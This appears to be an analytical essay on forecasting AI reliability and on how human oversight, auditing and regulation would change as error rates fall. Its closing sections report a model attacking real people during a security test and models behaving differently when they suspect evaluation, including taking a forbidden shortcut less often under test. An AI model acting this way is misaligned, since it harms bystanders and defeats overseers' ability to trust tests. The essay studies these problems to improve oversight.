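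alyssavance also wrote that each additional nine usually takes another unit of engineering effort. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work on self-driving for about five years, made the same point in a 2025 interview. He thought that every nine took the same amount of work, and that Tesla had gained two or three of them in his time there. That is about two years per nine, which happens to match Ord's estimate for AI agents. At that speed, a system that is right 99% of the time today would need eight years to gain four more nines and would reach one error in a million around the end of 2034.

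Language models have some advantages over cars. Developers can test them on millions of questions in a day, and a fix for one product can reach every user at once. But a car has a narrower job than a chatbot, and engineers can restrict it to streets they have mapped.

The cars also went into service well before they were nearly perfect. Waymo, as Google's project is now called, reported that by September 2025 its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. It estimated that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, an improvement of one nine. The cars had not driven far enough to show much about deaths, which would take at least 275 million miles.

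### Dates for the four domains

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of when AI will make fewer than one error in a million answers in any of the four domains. The closest forecasts, such as Cotra's and the dates for a 125-year time horizon, are about the length of task that AI can complete about half the time. All the future dates in the table are therefore the author's estimates.

| Domain | Version of the task | Main obstacle | When | Basis |
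|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A typed expression that an ordinary program evaluates | Unsuitable number formats, rare faulty chips | Already | Existing systems |
| Arithmetic | A problem in words that contains all the necessary information | Misread questions | 2029–2040 | Author's estimate |
| Formal proof | A short statement that experts have read, with a proof that several kernels accept | Proofs that exploit kernel bugs | Probably already for honest authors, 2027–2030 for any author | Author's estimate |
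| Formal proof | A theorem or software requirement that AI translates from prose | Ambiguous prose, no answer key | No date supported | No comparable tests over time |
| Factual recall | A lookup in a fixed official record | Checking the copy of the record | Already for short tables, 2027–2029 for large archives | Existing systems, then author's estimate |
| Factual recall | Any question, from memory or the web | Changing facts, errors in sources, ambiguity | No date supported | Error rate would level off too high |
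| Triage | Any patient, with one error in a million | No agreed answer, missing information | No date supported | Standard has no clear meaning |
| Triage | A short list of complaints, with fewer harms than current care | Very large trials | 2029–2033 | Author's estimate, for a less strict standard |

**Arithmetic.** The range for word problems assumes that the best systems now get about 1% of complete, clearly worded problems wrong. If errors halve every year, they reach one in a million in early 2040; if they halve every six months, in mid-2033. The earliest date, 2029, requires a halving every two months. That would be possible if AI doubled the speed of AI research and METR's horizons then doubled every two months instead of every four. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study which found that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, so the early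 date isn't absurd. But that date also assumes that the whole gain would go into reducing errors.

Testers could confirm that a system had reached the standard on these problems, because a program can write millions of them with known answers. The wording would have to vary much more than it does in a simple template. If the problems left out information, as the retirement problem did, the error rate would level off and the date would no longer apply.

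**Formal proof.** When the author is honest and the statement is short and well understood, a formal proof is probably reliable enough now. The estimate of 2027 to 2030 is for systems that accept thousands of proofs a day from AI models that might be searching for bugs. It assumes that programmers finish proving at least one kernel correct and that users routinely run a second one. A single new way of getting both kernels to accept a false proof would push the date back.

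Translation from prose has no estimated date because researchers haven't measured the same kind of translation error over several years. The mismatches in OpenAI's October papers are a poor starting point for a trend because many of them seem to come from unfinished work.

**Factual recall.** Copying a court's text or a bank's exchange rate doesn't need a better model, so the lookup estimates depend on somebody deciding to build the system. Most of the work is checking the archive and deciding which questions to refuse.

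If Google's seven-month halving time continued, answers to open questions would reach the standard in about 2036. It probably can't continue that long, because outdated or incorrect sources and ambiguous questions would by themselves cause far more than one error in a million.

**Triage.** The estimate of 2029 to 2033 is for reliability closer to Waymo's than to a calculator's. It allows time to choose a few medical complaints, follow about 200,000 patients in a trial, and get a regulator's approval. Regulators could move faster where patients now have no nurse to ask. Approval could take much longer if the trial found a group of emergencies that the system always missed, because the developer would have to fix the system and repeat much of the trial.

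## What would near-certain reliability change about human oversight?

If AI answers were almost certain to be right, checking most of them one at a time would waste people's time. People would do more good by checking the questions that go into the system, auditing random samples of its answers and investigating reports of harm. But people tend to stop checking carefully before an AI is reliable enough to justify stopping, and a low error rate in tests is weak evidence of reliability if the model behaves differently outside them.

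### When a check is worth its cost

A check that catches every error is worth doing if the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss the error would cause, is greater than the cost of the check. The table shows the most a check is worth.

| Loss from a wrong answer | 1 error in 100 | 1 error in 10,000 | 1 error in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1 | 1 cent | 0.01 cents |
| $10,000 | $100 | $1 | 1 cent |
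| $10 million | $100,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

If one answer in a million is wrong and each error loses $10,000, the expected loss is one cent per answer. At $30 an hour, one cent pays for about one second of work, so having someone reread each answer would cost more than it saves.

Factories have long used a similar rule. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two examples from a book by the quality expert W. Edwards Deming. A television maker spent 30 cents testing each circuit it bought, although only 15 in 100,000 were faulty and a faulty one cost $30 to put right. Testing would have saved money only if more than 1% were faulty. Each set had 60 circuits, so the company wasted nearly $18 per set. In a department store, one transaction in 1,000 contained a mistake, which cost $500 to correct, while a check cost 25 cents. The expected loss on an unchecked transaction was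 50 cents, so the store should have checked them all. The rule assumes a stable error rate, so a factory that stops inspecting every part still has to sample enough of them to notice a change.

Real checks take time and miss some errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) treats checking as a search in which the reviewer is more likely to find an error the longer they look. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, but missing it wastes 600 minutes. Finding it saves 590 minutes, or 118 for each minute of searching. Most drafts contain no error, so checking saves time overall only if more than about one draft in 118 (0.85%) is wrong. If only one draft in a million were wrong, the same check would save time only if a missed error wasted about five million minutes, or 40 years of one person's work.

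Better AI doesn't necessarily make the finished work more accurate. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the true error rate spends less time checking as the AI improves, and about 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. That share falls only when the AI's error rate drops below 0.85% and the reviewer stops checking.

Trusting AI drafts too much can waste more time than trusting them too little. Suppose more than 8.5% of drafts are wrong and a reviewer believes the error rate is a tenth of the true rate. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes on each draft, but the extra errors waste more time than that, for a net loss of 33 minutes. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only seven minutes to unnecessary checking. Lijo tested the effect of understating the error rate on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each AI-written business brief. When its instructions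 gave a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the stated rate was correct. The experiment didn't include human reviewers.

People have to check many answers before they can tell whether it is safe to stop checking. Lijo calculates that a reviewer needs to see 352 consecutive error-free drafts for the 0.85% threshold. For a threshold of one error in a million, the number is about three million, which few users could ever check. A developer or regulator could do the testing once for everyone, as long as users' questions resembled the ones in the test.

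### A thousand wrong answers a day

Even with an error rate of one in a million, a service that answers a billion questions a day would give 1,000 wrong answers daily. If each led to a $10,000 loss, its users would lose $10 million a day. Checking an answer would be worth at most a cent to an individual user, but the provider has more reason to act because one fix can protect everyone.

A model's errors often cluster, so the 1,000 errors could all concern the dose of one children's medicine. If 2,000 parents a day asked about that dose, half of them would get a wrong answer, and the AI's excellent average accuracy would hide this.

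Clustering can also make a fault easier to find. If the provider audited 10,000 random answers a day, it would encounter one of these errors about once every 100 days. But if one in 100 of the affected parents complained, it would receive ten complaints a day about the same medicine. Complaints reveal only the errors that users notice, and a parent whose child recovers anyway may never learn that the dose was wrong.

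### Why people miss rare errors

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

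Adding reviewers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in pictures of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, although the researchers had told them the proportion. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because voting favours the more common answer, which was wrong.

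Professionals have the same problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

Inattention is probably a large part of why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached that conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* after tracking how often 60 people's minds wandered during a search. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on automation, explains that people can't sustain close attention for hours, and that operators tend to trust a system too much when it fails once in ten million hours.

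Few remedies work. *Individual differences* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts in which targets were frequent and searchers got feedback, which raised detection but also caused more false alarms. Epping and colleagues had some success with a similar idea on a commercial platform where people label medical images. About 20% of the cells to be labelled were cancerous, and workers missed fewer of these when half of the practice images with feedback showed cancer.

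The targets in these experiments were far more common than one in a million. At an error rate that low, somebody who reviewed 500 answers every working day would see a wrong one about every eight years. The experiments used pictures, and a reviewer who works through the logic of a written answer may stay more alert than one who glances at images of cells. Still, it would be unwise to count on a reviewer to notice the one wrong answer.

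### Trust in wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that this bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

Wrong AI advice can make experts less accurate than no advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that when an AI was wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without its advice and 50% of the time with it. Letting the AI withhold doubtful advice raised the second figure to 55% but also increased false negatives, in which a clinician overlooks a patient who needs care. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education,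 people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

People can find fluent answers convincing even when they are wrong. In an experiment reported by UC Irvine (2025), 301 people estimated how likely a language model's answers were to be correct, and they consistently overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when phrases such as "I am not sure" reflected the model's internal confidence. That helps only if the model's confidence predicts whether its answers are correct, which it didn't in the psychiatric triage tests.

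Some evidence suggests that automation bias is a smaller problem in real jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by hurrying. Experts doing realistic work showed little or none. In the clinical trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who had not. So the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot, but the comparison doesn't show how many of its mistakes they would have caught.

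### Loss of skill

People who rely on AI may also become worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Four centres had introduced an AI that points out possible growths during the examination. The study compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, even though all 19 doctors were experienced. The study was not randomized, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

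A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used the AI and in 27.2% after they lost access to it. The plausible range runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian result therefore counts against a loss that large, but a smaller one is still possible.

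AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though it covered only six doctors. None of these studies shows what would happen to people who depended on a nearly perfect system for ten years and rarely did the work themselves.

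### The risky stretch before near-certainty

An AI could be most dangerous when it is reliable enough that people stop checking its answers but not reliable enough to go unchecked. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught fewer of a machine's failures when the machine was more reliable. The failures people miss could cancel the benefit of using a more reliable AI.

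| Wrong answers per million | Share that people catch | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 90% | 200 |
| 2,000 | None | 2,000 |
| 1 | None | 1 |

If people catch 90% of an AI's errors, the AI has to make a tenth as many errors before they can stop checking without letting more through. If they stop when it makes a fifth as many, twice as many errors get through as before. An organisation might also give a more accurate AI more important work, or dismiss the staff who knew how to check it.

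Other evidence suggests that more reliable machines are usually safer. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer, but total misses fell from 35,000 to 3,000 per million images. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites findings that people make more accurate decisions with more reliable aids, and that aids that are right less than about 70% to 75% of the time can be worse than none. It also notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect machine is.

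In Lijo's model, a better AI does almost no harm if the reviewer knows its true error rate. If reviewers stop at the first error they find, the share of drafts that go out wrong rises only from 0.60% to 0.84% as the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 2%. The risk therefore comes mainly from trust growing faster than reliability. For example, a company could stop checking because of a benchmark score, or because its staff haven't seen a mistake for a month.

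### Where checking would move

People who use calculators rarely check the division, but they check that they typed the right numbers. With near-certain AI, people would spend much of their remaining effort on similar checks. Someone planning for retirement would confirm when the deposits go in. A mathematician would read the formal statement and leave the proof to the computer. A nurse would make sure the patient had mentioned every symptom.

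Companies that buy AI should ask for more than an accuracy figure. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper about regulated firms, argues that the cost of checking may limit the use of AI more than the number of errors does. It advises buyers to ask whether a system can detect its own errors and whether they can trace its citations. It also suggests running the same input three times and confirming that cited passages exist. Both checks cost very little, but repeating an input won't expose errors the model makes every time.

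Auditors would check random answers to detect changes in the error rate. A team that checked 3,000 answers a day would need 1,000 days without an error to support a claim of no more than one error in a million. But if an update raised the error rate to one in 1,000, the team would have a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer on the first day, provided it recognised one. The research on rare targets suggests mixing known errors into the auditors' work and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. This would keep the auditors alert and measure what share of errors they catch. If they found 70 of 100 planted errors, the answers they checked would probably contain about 1.4 times as many real errors as they found, as long as the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones.

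Incident reports can reveal problems too rare to show up in an audit, such as the wrong dose for one medicine. This works only if users can easily report harm and somebody compares the reports to look for a common cause.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in uses it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. The Act's list also includes emergency patient triage.

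Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. The Act generally doesn't require a person to check every answer. But when a system identifies people from a distance, for instance by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

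Under Article 14, oversight should be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but a system with a low error rate is not exempt. A triage system that made one error in a million would still need somebody who could overrule it. That person might go years without seeing a mistake, and the experiments above suggest that they would be poorly prepared to recognise one.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, without changing the oversight requirements. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls them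 more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly gained time.

The US Food and Drug Administration judges medical AI product by product, and has already let an eye-screening system act without a clinician for one narrow use.

### Mistakes and deliberate misbehaviour

An AI makes a mistake when it tries to do what the user wants and fails, for instance by misreading a number. More knowledge or better arithmetic would not prevent deliberate misbehaviour, where the model can tell that an action is wrong and takes it anyway.

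An AI can correctly answer that an action is harmful and still take it. In July 2026, during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. That could be an ordinary mistake, but the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Those answers would have counted as correct on a quiz about which actions are harmful.

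A low error rate in testing predicts a low error rate in use only if the model acts the same way when nobody is testing it. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever it recognises a test, but otherwise gets one answer in 10,000 wrong. It could pass three million tests without an error, and its users would still get 100 wrong answers in every million.

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This suspicion does not necessarily change what a model does, and a plain arithmetic question gives much less reason for it than a staged chance to misbehave.

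Researchers disagree about how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, and cheema criticises Anthropic for barely estimating whether the choices became better or worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version (57% versus 53%). The experiment covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

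Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

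Audits of real use rely less than tests do on the assumption that models behave the same way in tests as in real use. If auditors choose which answers to examine after the model has produced them, their choice can't affect the answers. A large gap between the error rates in tests and in audits would be a reason to distrust the tests.

### Why proofs depend less on good behaviour than triage does

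A proof checker examines every proof, so its user doesn't have to predict how the model will behave. If a model wrote careful proofs in tests and careless ones afterwards, the checker would reject the careless ones and the user would lose only time. Bugs in the checker and misstated theorems remain a risk. A second checker can guard against the bugs, and a person who reads the theorem's statement can guard against misstatements, and neither defence relies on the model's record in tests.

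In triage, nobody can confirm the advice when the patient receives it. A hospital that lets an AI work alone has to trust that it will be as accurate with real patients as it was on the test cases. If the AI began sending home more people who needed care, the hospital might not find out for days, or at all. To catch this, the hospital would have to contact a random sample of the patients sent home, whether or not they had complained, and ask what happened to them.
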